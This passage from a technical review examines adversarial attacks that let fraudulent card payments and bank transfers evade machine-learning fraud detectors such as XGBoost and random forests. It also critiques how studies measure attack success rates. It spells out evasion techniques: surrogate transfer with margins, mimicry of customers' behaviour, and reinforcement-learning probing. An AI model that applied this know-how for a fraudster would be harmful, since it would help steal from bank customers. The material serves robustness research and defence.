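Lunghi and colleagues point out that training the surrogate is difficult. Surrogate attacks generally need labelled data, and a random sample of card payments is nearly all genuine. At a fraud rate of 0.2 percent, 10,000 stolen records would contain about 20 frauds, which is very little to learn from.

### When a change carries over

The attack succeeds only if the change transfers, meaning that the bank's model also accepts the altered payment. Suppose an attacker's surrogate matches the invented three-tree model except for one split, which is at 250 euros instead of 200. On the surrogate, lowering the headphones order to 250 euros and choosing a merchant in a familiar country brings the score to 0.12, below the threshold of 0.2. But the bank's model still treats 250 euros as a high amount, so it scores the payment at 0.40 and flags it.

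The smallest change that fools the surrogate is therefore a poor choice for a transfer attack, because it stops right at the surrogate's split and the bank's split is probably somewhere else. The attacker can leave a margin by going further past the same split. At 150 euros, the order scores 0.12 on both models. The attacker can also cross an extra split. If the attacker keeps the amount at 250 euros but also waits until an hour has passed, the bank's model scores the order 0.17 and accepts it.

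Attack software can build in a margin by aiming for a lower score. The full version of the new ZOO loss in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* is:

loss = max(p − τ, −ν)

Here p is the fraud score, τ is the decision threshold and ν is the margin. With a threshold of 0.2 and a margin of 0.1, the loss keeps falling until the score reaches 0.1. An attacker minimizing this loss on the surrogate above would also wait, which lowers the surrogate's score from 0.12 to 0.04, but would never reduce the amount below 250 euros, because the surrogate's score is flat there.

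The surrogate's threshold must also be about as strict as the bank's, and the attacker must estimate the card's aggregated features well enough. An error in either can cause the surrogate to accept a payment that the bank would flag.

Changes often transfer between very different kinds of model. *Foe for Fraud* suggests that this happens because models trained on the same data learn similar decision boundaries, and because a large enough shift in the important features will mislead any of them. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, also gives the first explanation.

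*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) identifies two main factors in whether an attack built on a surrogate also works on the target, which are the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. In a malware detection experiment in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026), changes made in a single step on a neural network fooled a random forest more often than changes refined over many steps. The paper's explanation is that the refined changes fit the neural network too closely, exploiting quirks that the forest doesn't share.

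### XGBoost and five other detectors of bank transfer fraud

Carminati and colleagues ran a much fuller experiment on fraud data, and one of their six targets was an XGBoost model with 200 trees. They used two datasets of online bank transfers from the same banking group, one with 548,833 transfers from 2012–2013 and the other with 470,801 from 2014–2015. Neither contained any frauds, so the researchers worked with banking experts to add made-up ones, which were about 1 percent of transfers. In some of these, the fraudster uses a customer's stolen login details to make transfers from another device, and in others, malware on the customer's device hijacks a transfer.

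The surrogate was a random forest, which the paper calls an oracle. The attacker submits only the transfers that the oracle classifies as legitimate, so the attack doesn't need gradients.

The researchers simulated three plans: 20 transfers of 2,500 euros per victim, 10 of 10,000 euros, and 5 of 15,000 euros. Each plan had 1,600 transfers in total. The researchers trained the detectors on transfers made between October and January, and the attacks took place in February. Each detector flagged the 1 percent of transfers with the highest scores.

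| Target | Recall before the attack | Evasion rate with partial or no knowledge | Planned transfers made with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96% | 52–65% | 31–39% |
| Autoencoder and random forest | 90% | 45–90% | 28–32% |
| XGBoost | 94% | 73–93% | 57–73% |
| Neural network | 87% | 85–93% | 68–78% |
| Banksealer, the bank's own system | 12% | 75–95% | 22–97% |
| Logistic regression | 46% | 98–100% | 97–100% |

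The evasion rate is the share of submitted transfers that the target accepts. The abstract gives a range of 60 to 100 percent, but the full results go down to 52 percent for the random forest and 45 percent for the detector that combines a random forest with an autoencoder, a neural network that looks for unusual records. (One table in the paper also swaps the labels of XGBoost and logistic regression. The model descriptions and the results agree with each other, so the figures above should be right.)

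An attacker with full knowledge always had an evasion rate of 100 percent, because the oracle was then a copy of the bank's model and the attacker submitted only transfers that the copy accepted. The last column is more informative because it gives the share of planned transfers that this attacker could make. XGBoost accepted nearly twice as many of them as the random forest did.

The results fit Demontis's first factor, the target's own vulnerability, better than they fit similarity between the models. The oracle was a random forest, so if similarity decided the outcome, the random forest target should have been one of the easiest to attack, but it was one of the hardest. Logistic regression missed more than half of the ordinary invented frauds before the attack and almost everything afterwards.

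### How much the attacker's knowledge mattered

The next table gives the evasion rates for XGBoost alone. The figures in brackets are recalculated from the amount of money stolen.

| Attacker's knowledge | 20 transfers of €2,500 | 10 transfers of €10,000 | 5 transfers of €15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 80% (54%) | 84% (64%) | 87% (80%) |
| Black-box with data | 76% (47%) | 78% (61%) | 83% (73%) |
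| Grey-box | 84% (62%) | 73% (56%) | 93% (85%) |
| White-box | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |

The two sets of figures differ because Carminati and colleagues calculate an evasion rate for each victim and then average those rates. Suppose the attacker submits one transfer from one customer's account and 19 from another's, and the bank accepts the single transfer and five of the 19. The evasion rates are 100 and 26 percent, which average 63 percent, but the bank accepted only six of the 20 transfers, or 30 percent.

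The success rate per submitted transfer can be estimated from the amount stolen. In the first black-box plan, the attacker submitted 936 of the 1,600 planned transfers (58.5 percent) and stole 1,265,751 euros from customers whose bank used XGBoost. At 2,500 euros each, about 506 transfers succeeded, or 54 percent of those submitted. The same calculation gives 100 percent in every white-box case, as expected.

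By either measure, the XGBoost results fit the study's overall finding that extra knowledge made little difference until the attacker knew everything. An attacker with the bank's training data even did slightly worse than one with only the older dataset.

The finding needs some caution because the oracles differed in tree depth as well as in how much the attacker was assumed to know. The oracle trained on the bank's own data had trees at most 8 levels deep, while the others had up to 14 levels. A deeper oracle might have made better use of the bank's data.

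The black-box attacker also had more help than the name suggests. The older dataset came from the same bank, so the study doesn't test transfer between banks, as the researchers acknowledge. The frauds in both datasets were synthetic, so the oracle and the detectors probably learned similar fraud patterns. A real fraudster would have to rely on whatever frauds the stolen data contained.

Carminati and colleagues don't report how many transfers of the same amounts would have succeeded at randomly chosen times, so it is hard to tell how much the oracle contributed. They do report that in the black-box setting, XGBoost flagged at least one transfer for 69 percent of victims when the attacker planned 20 transfers per victim, and for 26 percent when the attacker planned five. If the bank froze an account after the first alert, some of the transfers counted as successes would never have happened.

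*AdvBench*, a later thesis by Biarese from the same university, compared this kind of attack with gradient-based attacks that use a neural surrogate. XGBoost was again one of the targets. The gradient-based attacks stole far less money unless the attacker knew everything about the detector, which Biarese attributes to a less precise surrogate. However, the transfers these attacks did submit evaded detection more often, so an attack can steal little in total and still have a high success rate per attempt.

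### Forty-four frauds in a production system

The best evidence that a surrogate attack can work on a deployed detector is the production test by Cartella and colleagues, who used a surrogate to create their 44 altered frauds. The system gave 35 of them (80 percent) a lower risk score than the originals. It accepted six, a success rate of 13.6 percent, but with so few attempts the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 27 percent.

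At least 29 of the frauds therefore moved closer to being accepted, but not far enough. A larger margin might have got more of them accepted, and Cartella and colleagues propose aiming for a lower threshold in future tests.

They don't disclose what the system does, what model it uses or how they obtained the data for the surrogate, so it is unclear whether the target was a boosted tree model or the transactions were card payments. They assume the attacker has the training data, and a fraudster with worse data would probably have succeeded less often. The drop from their 100 percent on the German Credit data to 13.6 percent can't be attributed to the surrogate alone, because the target and the data also changed.

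### Thirty-four out of thirty-six

*Foe for Fraud* reports a far higher success rate of 94 percent on the ULB/Kaggle card data. The surrogate was a logistic regression and the target was a random forest, so the study has no result for boosted trees.

The attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every column by the same amount ε in a single step:

altered value = original value + ε × sign of the loss's slope

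The logistic regression caught 92 percent of the frauds in the test set before the attack and 56 percent with ε at 2.2. A test set of this size should contain about 98 frauds, so the model's prediction changed from fraud to legitimate for roughly 36 of them. The researchers then tested only those 36 on the random forest, which misclassified 34.

The 94 percent is therefore the success rate among changes that had already fooled the surrogate. A fraudster would also submit only those changes, so 94 percent is a reasonable estimate of success per submission in this experiment. But the 34 successes make up only about a third of the frauds in the test set, because the fraudster would have had to give up on nearly two-thirds of them.

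A bigger problem is that the altered records may not match any real payment. In the paper's example, the amount falls from 19.73 to 17.53 and the time moves by 2.2 seconds, which any fraudster could manage. But the other 28 columns are anonymised PCA mixtures, and each of them also moves by 2.2, one of them from −0.002 to −2.202. The study also includes no test of random shifts of the same size, so the forest may simply be bad at classifying records so far from the originals.

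Two of the reported results are inconsistent. The first is the random forest's performance before the attack. One table gives a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.95, but the table of counts shows 96 frauds caught, none missed and five false alarms, which gives a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 1.00. Swapping the rows and columns of the counts would make the two tables agree, but the test set would then contain 101 frauds, and the paper's split should give about 98. The error doesn't necessarily affect the 34 successes, but it makes the baseline hard to trust.

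The other odd result is that the logistic regression's recall stays at 0.56 for every ε above 2.2. FGSM lowers the log-odds of a logistic regression by ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights, so every fraud should eventually fall below the threshold as ε grows. Rounding might explain the plateau. If the model's probability of fraud rounds to exactly 1, the computed slope is zero and FGSM changes nothing. In that case, FGSM never altered the most obvious frauds, and the 36 were the easier ones. *Foe for Fraud* suggests instead that large changes may move records beyond the boundary in a way that no longer matters, but that can't explain a plateau in a linear model.

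An experiment in the appendix to Carminati and colleagues' paper gave nearly the opposite result. They altered the aggregated features of invented bank frauds to fool a neural network, then tested the altered records on a random forest trained on the same data and features. The two more successful algorithms fooled the neural network on 98 and 99 percent of the frauds but the forest on only 16 percent. A third, which looks for very small changes, fooled the neural network on 12 percent and the forest on 9 percent.

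Training both models on the same data is not enough to make a change transfer. The malware result suggests one reason for the difference, since Carminati's algorithms refine a change over many steps and FGSM takes a single large step. But the data, the surrogates and the size of the changes also differed. *When AI Meets Wall Street* cites the *Foe for Fraud* figures as evidence that different models have similar decision boundaries, but one small experiment on one pair of models is too little evidence for that claim.

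### Boosted trees as the target

There is little evidence that these attacks transfer to boosted trees on card data. Zeng and colleagues attack XGBoost only by querying it, and the results that Xiao and colleagues summarise are not specific to boosted trees.

*Black-Box Adversarial Entry in Finance through Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Agarwal and Ratha, 2021) applies mathematical operations directly to the features, without using a surrogate or referring to any particular classifier, and compares how several traditional classifiers respond. The comparison shows which features each classifier is sensitive to. It is a useful test of robustness, but it doesn't show how well a fraudster could do by training an imitation of the bank's model.

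The most detailed recent results for XGBoost come from loan data. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) attacked nine models trained on the same tasks and tested the altered records from each model on all the others. The attack combines gradient-based and evolutionary search and respects the rules that link the fields. On the Lending Club data, XGBoost's recall without an attack was 67.9 percent.

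| Model used to find the changes | Its own recall under attack | XGBoost's recall on the same records |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost itself | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| VIME, a neural network | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| RLN, a neural network | 0.0% | 11.8% |
| TabNet, a neural network | 0.3% | 24.2% |
| TabPFNv2, a foundation model | 9.2% | 32.7% |
| Random forest | 27.5% | 42.1% |
| STG, a neural network | 52.6% | 58.5% |

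Changes found by attacking VIME damaged XGBoost as much as a direct attack did, while those found on a random forest, the model most like XGBoost, did much less damage. The main reason seems to be that the attack often failed on the random forest, and a change that doesn't fool the surrogate is unlikely to fool the target. Counting only the records that fooled the surrogate, as *Foe for Fraud* does, might make the random forest look like a considerably better surrogate.

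TabPFNv2 may be more useful to a fraudster than VIME. It needs no training, only labelled examples to compare new records with. Djilani and colleagues gave it at most 10,000 of the more than one million loans, but the changes crafted against it still cut XGBoost's recall by about half. A modest stolen sample could therefore be enough for an attack. However, about a fifth of these loans are in the positive class, and a sample of card payments would contain far fewer frauds.

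The best surrogate also depends on the data. When the task was to recognise phishing addresses, VIME was one of the weaker surrogates, and attacks built on it lowered XGBoost's recall from 97.4 percent to 72.9 percent. The most effective surrogate, a neural network called TabTransformer, lowered it to 46.6 percent, compared with 16.3 percent for a direct attack. An attacker has to submit payments to find out which surrogate works best, but a bank can try them all on its own model.

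## Attacks that imitate customers or learn from approvals

Boundary, ZOO and the exact searches all start from one fraudulent payment, such as the headphones order, and look for a change that gets it accepted. A fraudster with stolen cards may not care about any particular order. They can compose payments from scratch, and they want as many as possible to succeed before the cards run out.

Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, call this an indiscriminate attack and note that researchers had largely ignored it. Their simplest version starts from one input that the classifier accepts and submits random variations on it. It widens the variations while the classifier accepts most of them and narrows them when it doesn't. The attacker then mixes pairs of accepted inputs to produce new inputs. Mixing can fail against trees.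 For example, the three-tree model accepts a payment of 1,000 euros after two hours and one of 100 euros after ten minutes, both in a familiar country. But it flags a payment of 325 euros after 37.5 minutes, which mixes one part of the larger payment with three parts of the smaller.

Sethi and Kantardzic let the attacker send a fixed number of probes before the attack begins. Card fraudsters have no such probing phase, so with each payment they can either test something new or repeat what has worked best so far. Lunghi and colleagues call this the exploration-exploitation trade-off in the FRAUD-RLA paper.

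Suppose a fraudster knows a kind of payment that succeeds 30 percent of the time. An untested kind has a one-in-four chance of succeeding 60 percent of the time, and otherwise succeeds 10 percent of the time. Five attempts are enough to tell which rate applies. With 20 attempts left, testing the new kind first gives 6.75 successes on average, against 6 for keeping to the known kind. With six attempts left, testing gives an average of 1.5 successes, against 1.8.

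Attacks designed for images can't manage this trade-off, since they use roughly the same number of queries on every fraud and carry no information from one to the next. That probably helps explain why naive random sampling beat the established attacks in the 2024 comparison by Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi.

### Imitating genuine payments

A mimicry attack, an idea from intrusion detection, builds a statistical model of genuine behaviour and draws transactions from it. Unlike a surrogate attack, it can use an unlabelled sample of payments, because nearly all of them will be genuine.

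Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018), in *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System*, worked out a demanding version for bank transfers. Their attacker watches each victim through malware, then chooses the amounts and times of transfers to solve an optimisation problem:

maximise the total amount stolen

subject to:

- the risk score of each transfer stays below a chosen level
- the total amount and the daily and monthly numbers of transfers stay below the victim's own limits

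Each limit is the customer's average plus one standard deviation. If a customer transfers an average of 900 euros a month, with a standard deviation of 300, the limit is 1,200 euros, which leaves the attacker about 300 euros.

The target was Banksealer, which scores transfers against histograms of each customer's past behaviour and isn't a tree model. In a test on customers with enough history, the attacker injected about a hundred frauds that imitated the customers' behaviour. Analysts checking the top-scoring 1 percent of transfers would have caught 19 or 20 percent of these imitations, compared with 90 to 98 percent of ordinary invented frauds using stolen login details. Checking the top 5 percent would have caught every imitation, but only 30 to 43 percent of them when the test included customers with little history.

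The mimicry attack that Lunghi and colleagues use as a baseline for FRAUD-RLA is far simpler. The attacker can't see anyone's history, so they fit a distribution to a sample of genuine transactions and draw the features they control from it. On simulated card payments, with every feature under the attacker's control, a random forest accepted 84 or 85 percent of draws from distributions that capture how features vary together, but only 67 or 68 percent when the attacker drew each feature separately. A sample of 1,000 transactions worked about as well as the whole training set, so a fraudster wouldn't need a large data leak.

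### How FRAUD-RLA learns

FRAUD-RLA needs no transactions in advance. It uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm improves its choices by trial and error, guided by a reward. Lunghi and colleagues write a transaction as the features that the fraudster controls, those they know but can't change, and those they can't see:

x = (x_c, x_k, x_u)

The detector f combines a classifier with a hand-written rule. It returns 1 if either declines the payment and 0 if both accept it. The reward is therefore 1 − f(x), which is 1 for an accepted payment and 0 for a declined one.

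Each attempt goes as follows:

1. The fraudster receives a card with its known and unknown features.
2. A small neural network, the policy, reads the known features and outputs a normal distribution over the controllable ones.
3. The algorithm draws the controllable features from this distribution and submits the payment.
4. It records the reward and updates the policy.

Reinforcement learning usually deals with sequences of actions. Here, each payment is a separate one-step problem, and the next attempt has new values for both the known and unknown features. This simplification leaves out fraudsters who use the same card several times and change its history with each payment.

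The updates use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. A second network predicts the reward from the known features. If it predicts 0.3 and the detector accepts the payment, the reward is 0.7 higher than predicted, and the update makes similar choices more likely. If the detector declines the payment, the reward is 0.3 lower than predicted, and the update makes similar choices less likely. PPO limits how much one update can change the policy, so a single lucky payment doesn't have too much effect.

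The policy also learns the spread of each feature, which is wide when the algorithm is still exploring and narrow when it mostly repeats what has worked. It learns how the features vary together as well. Lunghi and colleagues give the example of a terminal in a luxury shop, where both the amount and the type of card are likely to differ from those elsewhere.

The reward is the same for an accepted payment of five euros as for one of 500, so the success rates below don't measure how much a fraudster would steal. El-Awady's earlier reinforcement-learning attack, which Lunghi and colleagues describe in their 2023 paper, instead maximises revenue from a set of stolen cards.

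### Results against a random forest

Lunghi and colleagues attacked a random forest and a neural network on three kinds of data: simulated card payments, the ULB/Kaggle dataset, and artificial clusters of points. They balanced every dataset so that half the transactions were frauds. They used the same PPO settings throughout, arguing that a fraudster couldn't tune the attack in advance.

The table gives the share of attempts that the random forest and the rule accepted. "Fixed" features are those that the fraudster knows but can't change. The last column shows the results of the best mimicry attack.

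| Data | Features out of the fraudster's control | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULB/Kaggle | None | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| ULB/Kaggle | 50% unknown | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| ULB/Kaggle | 25% fixed, 50% unknown | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Simulated | None | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Simulated | Card aggregates unknown | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
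| Simulated | Terminal aggregates unknown | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Simulated | Both unknown | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

These running averages include the early failures. With full control of the simulated payments, the attack succeeded on 45 of the first 300 attempts and about 3,000 of the first 4,000. Its success rate over the last 3,000 attempts was about 88 percent. Mimicry still did better overall because it wasted no attempts on learning.

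The ULB/Kaggle results are hard to relate to real payments. PCA mixed the original features together, so Lunghi and colleagues chose at random which of the resulting columns the fraudster could control. Even with 75 percent of the columns outside the fraudster's control, the attack could set the other seven or eight directly, and each may mix raw features with aggregates that no fraudster can choose. The 0.64 shows that the attack can work with a lot of information missing, but it doesn't estimate how often a real fraudster would succeed.

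The last row is much closer to card fraud because the fraudster controls only features of the transaction itself. The forest accepted 28 percent of FRAUD-RLA's attempts. The forest's recall on ordinary test data was 0.82, so it already missed 18 percent of frauds without any attack, and FRAUD-RLA added about ten percentage points. Drawing the controllable features from a uniform distribution, with no feedback, got 26 percent accepted, so most of the increase didn't come from learning.

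The ten points are approximate. The recall appears to describe the classifier without the rule, and the rule would have stopped some of the frauds that the forest missed, so the real gain may be somewhat larger.

It is also unclear how strict the rule was. Suppose it rejected the most extreme 10 percent of values in each of 15 columns that the fraudster couldn't change. If those columns were independent, only 0.9^15, or 21 percent, of even genuine transactions would pass. Yet the attack succeeded on 89 percent of attempts on ULB/Kaggle with half of the 30 features unknown. The columns aren't fully independent, but the rule must have been looser than that or covered only some of the features.

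### Why hidden features set a ceiling

Suppose a fraudster attacking the three-tree model can choose only the amount, and doesn't know how recently the cardholder paid or whether the card has been used in the merchant's country before. If each of those two conditions holds for half of the stolen cards, independently, both hold for a quarter of them, and the model flags those payments at any amount. A fraudster who always stays at or below 200 euros therefore succeeds 75 percent of the time, and practice can't improve on that.

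Mimicry gets close to this ceiling immediately. If 10 percent of genuine payments are above 200 euros, the fraudster picks an amount above 200 euros one time in ten and succeeds 70 percent of the time. A learning algorithm can improve on that by at most five percentage points, and it could lose more than that while exploring.

On the simulated data, hiding the terminal's aggregates weakened the attack more than hiding the card's. The simulator's features include the terminal's recent fraud rate, which neither customers nor fraudsters generally know, as Lunghi and colleagues note in the 2023 paper. A real fraudster could move to a different shop, but FRAUD-RLA cannot choose the terminal history that comes with each attempt.

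With a quarter of the features fixed and half unknown, FRAUD-RLA succeeded on only about 3 percent of attempts on the easiest of the three artificial-cluster problems, where the forest had a recall of 1.00. On the hardest, where recall was 0.74, it succeeded on about 61 percent.

Knowing a feature without controlling it made little difference. The simulator generates cards and terminals independently, so knowing about one doesn't help predict the other. On ULB/Kaggle, success was 0.69 with half the features fixed and a quarter unknown, and 0.64 with a quarter fixed and half unknown. Lunghi and colleagues say the effect needs more testing.

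Some evidence supports treating the aggregates as unknown. In a 2023 paper, Lunghi and three co-authors generated extra examples of fraud for training detectors by modelling how fraudsters behave over time. In a doctoral thesis completed in October 2025, Lunghi built on this work with experiments on real industrial data and concluded that fraudsters know little about the cards they steal.

### Are thousands of attempts realistic?

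In the FRAUD-RLA setup, a decline blocks the card as well as the payment. When the fraudster knows neither kind of aggregate, 4,000 attempts result in 1,120 successful payments and 2,880 blocked cards. Without the attack, a forest that misses 18 percent of frauds would let 720 through, so the fraudster gains about 400 extra payments but needs thousands of cards.

A smaller operation gains very little. Over 300 attempts, the attack succeeds 72 times, compared with 54 for unaltered frauds. With full control of the features, it succeeds only 45 times in the first 300 attempts, so a fraudster who stopped there would have done better with unaltered frauds. A large criminal group could pool results from many cards, but the issuer would meanwhile be watching for repeated patterns and updating its model.

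Lunghi and colleagues acknowledge that FRAUD-RLA doesn't handle categories, such as the type of merchant, and that it ignores limits on how often someone can pay without raising an alarm. They suggest trying contextual bandits, algorithms designed for single-step choices like these, which might learn from fewer attempts.

The thesis presents FRAUD-RLA mainly as a tool for assessing detectors. In a 2026 book chapter that reviews attacks on fraud detection, Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi write that researchers have largely ignored the field.

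### What this means for boosted trees

Lunghi and colleagues didn't test boosted trees, but FRAUD-RLA could attack them without modification, because it needs only accept or decline decisions. The ceiling applies to boosted trees too, because if the hidden features contribute enough to the log-odds, no choice of amount can bring the score below the threshold. But the ceiling depends on the model as well as the features. On the simulated payments with both kinds of aggregate unknown, the neural network had almost the same recall as the forest, 0.81, yet it accepted 97 percent of FRAUD-RLA's 4,000 attempts. Mimicry succeeded against it only 33 percent of the time, so learning from the decisions greatly improved the attack in this case.

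Boosted trees probably behave more like the forest, because in both the score stops changing once a feature passes its last split. An attacker can't keep lowering the score by pushing the same feature further, as they sometimes can with a neural network. But the 28 percent isn't a safe estimate for XGBoost or LightGBM, since XGBoost was easier to evade than the random forest in the surrogate attacks on bank transfers. Boosting may also rely more heavily than a forest on a few strong features, which would help the bank if those features were aggregates but help the fraudster if they were features like the amount.

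The balanced data add to the uncertainty. The simulated forest had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.82 on a test set with equal numbers of frauds and genuine payments, so it flagged about 4 percent of genuine payments. Melo and colleagues allowed their LightGBM model to flag only 1 percent. If a bank raised the forest's threshold to meet that limit, it would miss more frauds even without an attack, and FRAUD-RLA would probably succeed more often as well.

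## What a reported success rate measures

Published success rates for attacks like these run from 0 to 100 percent, and much of that range comes from how researchers count. Dyrmishi and colleagues define the attack success rate as the number of altered inputs that the model misclassifies, divided by the number that the attack generated. Some researchers attack every fraud in a test set, some attack only the frauds that the model flags, and some attack only those that have already fooled another model. Researchers also choose the threshold, the budget, the number of queries and what to do with invalid records.

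### One attack, several rates

Suppose the invented three-tree model scores a test set of 100 frauds at its usual threshold of 0.2. Forty frauds meet all three of the model's conditions: a high amount, a recent payment and a new merchant country. Another forty have a high amount and meet one of the other two conditions. The last twenty meet one condition or none. The model flags the first eighty and misses the rest.

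The attack lowers every amount above 200 euros to 200. The forty frauds that met two conditions now meet only one, so the model accepts them. The forty that met all three now meet two and score 0.33, so the model still flags them.

| What the researcher counts | Accepted after the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds that the model flagged before the attack | 40 of 80 | 50% |
| All frauds in the test set | 60 of 100 | 60% |
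| Flagged frauds, with the threshold left at 0.5 | 40 of 40 | 100% |

The second rate includes the twenty frauds that the model would have missed anyway. In the last row, the model flags only the forty frauds that score 0.71, and the attack brings all of them below 0.5. All three rates are correct, but they measure different things. The 50 percent rate measures what the attack adds, and the 60 percent rate measures how much fraud gets through in total. The 100 percent rate applies to a more lenient detector than the one the bank runs.

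Some studies instead report robust accuracy, the share of altered inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that robust accuracy and the success rate add up to 100 percent only if the attack starts from inputs that the model originally classified correctly. In the example, the model still catches 40 of the 100 frauds. Subtracting that from 100 percent gives 60 percent, but the attack succeeded on only half of the frauds that the model originally caught.

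The first black-box plan that Carminati and colleagues tried against XGBoost has at least four success rates. The paper's evasion rate is 80 percent, averaged over victims. The bank accepted 54 percent of all submitted transfers and 32 percent of those originally planned, and it flagged nothing for 31 percent of the victims. This last figure would be more informative for a bank that freezes an account after the first alert.

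### Thresholds, budgets and queries

A threshold of 0.5 can be strict for one model and lenient for another, so the share of genuine cases that a model flags shows its strictness better. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, the XGBoost model flagged more than half of the good loan applications. The random forest that Lunghi and colleagues attacked with simulated payments flagged about 4 percent of genuine payments. The forest in *Foe for Fraud* flagged at most five of nearly 57,000 genuine payments. A bank that could tolerate a false positive rate of 1 percent would set a much lower threshold for that forest, and might then catch some of the 34 altered frauds that got through.

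Perturbation budgets are also hard to compare, because papers use different units and no formula converts one into another. Zeng and colleagues let each numerical column move by 0.1 standard deviations and Rajhans and Khawarev by up to 0.3, while *Foe for Fraud* moved every column by 2.2 in its own units. Melo and colleagues use a cost scale, and Kireev and colleagues use dollars.

Rajhans and Khawarev's average accuracy includes the accuracy at a limit of zero, where there is no attack, so it probably makes XGBoost look more robust than it was at the largest limit.

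The number of queries affects both an attack's chance of success and how its success rate is calculated. Melo and colleagues count a fraud as a success if any of its 500 random tries works, while Lunghi and colleagues count each payment as a separate attempt. If each try had a 0.5 percent chance of working, the first method would give a success rate of 92 percent and the second 0.5 percent.

### Filtering invalid records or avoiding them

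Suppose 30 of the 40 successful changes in the three-tree example are impossible because the merchants involved sell nothing for less than 300 euros. A researcher who overlooks this still reports a success rate of 50 percent, while one who discards the invalid records afterwards reports 10 of 80, or 12.5 percent.

But a fraudster who knew the merchants' prices could leave the amount alone and remove the payment's other condition, by waiting an hour or choosing a merchant in a familiar country. The model would score all thirty payments at 0.17 and accept them, so an attack that takes prices into account from the start again succeeds on 40 of 80 frauds. The 12.5 percent success rate reflects the first attack's poor design and is little evidence of how well the detector resists attacks.

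Zeng and colleagues built FraudBench to measure this effect. It covers four datasets: the Kaggle card data, IEEE-CIS, Sparkov's simulated card payments and Lending Club loans. On each dataset, they trained a small neural network, an XGBoost model, and an ensemble that averages the fraud probabilities of those two and a logistic regression. They then evaluated attacks under up to four protocols.

| Protocol | During the attack | After the attack |
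|---|---|---|
| A | No validity rules | Keep every altered record |
| B | No validity rules | Reject invalid records |
| C1 | Repair the record after every step | Check which records are valid |
| C2 | Repair the record and change only editable features | Check which records are valid |

The repair recalculates the instalment for loans and restores valid one-hot categories for IEEE-CIS and Sparkov. Zeng and colleagues had no validity rules for the Kaggle data, so they used only A and B there and expected no difference between the two.

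The main attack is CAPGD, a ten-step gradient-based method for tabular data. It needs a differentiable model, so the results below are for the neural network. Each count is the number of valid records whose prediction the attack changed, averaged over three runs, which is why the counts have decimals.

| Data | Measure | No attack | A | B | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | Valid changed predictions | – | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
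| Lending Club | PR-AUC | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.306 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS | Valid changed predictions | – | 0 | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | PR-AUC | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.433 | 0.079 | 0.412 |
| Sparkov | Valid changed predictions | – | 0 | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| Sparkov | PR-AUC | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.626 | 0.440 | 0.501 |
| Kaggle | Valid changed predictions | – | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Kaggle | PR-AUC | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.598 | – | – |

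On the loan data, filtering the unconstrained attack's output left 3.7 valid successes, while building the rules into the attack produced 2,832.3 with the same budget. The unconstrained attack changed the instalment separately from the loan amount, so nearly all its output was invalid. A researcher who used only the filtering method, protocol B, could have concluded that the model was almost impossible to evade.

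C2 produced more valid successes than C1 on the loans, even though it allows fewer changes. About 73 percent of the predictions that C1 changed belonged to valid records, so it must have changed about 2,830 in total, almost as many as C2. Restricting the editable features probably created no new evasions. C1 repairs the instalment but can still break other rules, such as the one that a borrower can't have more open accounts than accounts in total. C2 doesn't change the credit-bureau fields that a borrower can't edit, so it would avoid such errors.

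On IEEE-CIS, the same restriction cut valid successes from 93.7 to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the editable features overlap with those the model relies on. Borrowers can change fields that are important to the loan model, such as loan amount and stated income. Most IEEE-CIS columns are anonymised, and the researchers chose a conservative list of editable ones. The 4.3 therefore depends on that list as well as on the model, and a fraudster who could influence some of the anonymised columns would probably do better.

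Zeng and colleagues also report a filtered success rate, the share of changed predictions that belong to valid records. In the three-tree example, it would be 10 of 40, or 25 percent. It describes the quality of an attack's output and can't replace the success rate. For example, C2 has a filtered success rate of 100 percent on IEEE-CIS but averages only 4.3 successes.

### What the FraudBench figures leave unclear

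The count of successful attacks includes any valid record whose prediction changes, so it can include genuine payments that the model begins to flag, which doesn't help a fraudster. On Sparkov, an unconstrained Square Attack changed an average of 163 of the neural network's predictions, but the test set contains only about 156 frauds, so some of the changed predictions were almost certainly for genuine payments.

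PR-AUC under attack also needs careful interpretation, because its lowest possible value is above zero. About 20 percent of the loans are defaults, so a random ranking would score about 0.20, and a ranking that put every default below every good loan would still score about 0.11. The neural network scores 0.105 under attacks A, C1 and C2, which is effectively the minimum, so PR-AUC can't be used to distinguish these attacks, even though they differ enormously in how many valid records they produce.

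PR-AUC can fall even when an attack changes none of a model's predictions. On the Kaggle data, CAPGD lowered the neural network's PR-AUC from 0.683 to 0.598 by changing the order of the scores, though no score crossed the threshold.

The scores under protocol B are the easiest to misread. On IEEE-CIS, essentially none of the records altered by CAPGD were valid, yet the PR-AUC under B is 0.433, the same as with no attack. Discarding the invalid records would have left nothing to score, so the calculation apparently replaces each invalid record with its original. A high score under B can therefore simply mean that the attack produced few valid records, and Zeng and colleagues warn against reading it as robustness.

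### FraudBench's results for XGBoost

Zeng and colleagues attacked XGBoost with Square Attack and, on some of the data, HopSkipJump. The table gives PR-AUC, except in the column for valid records.

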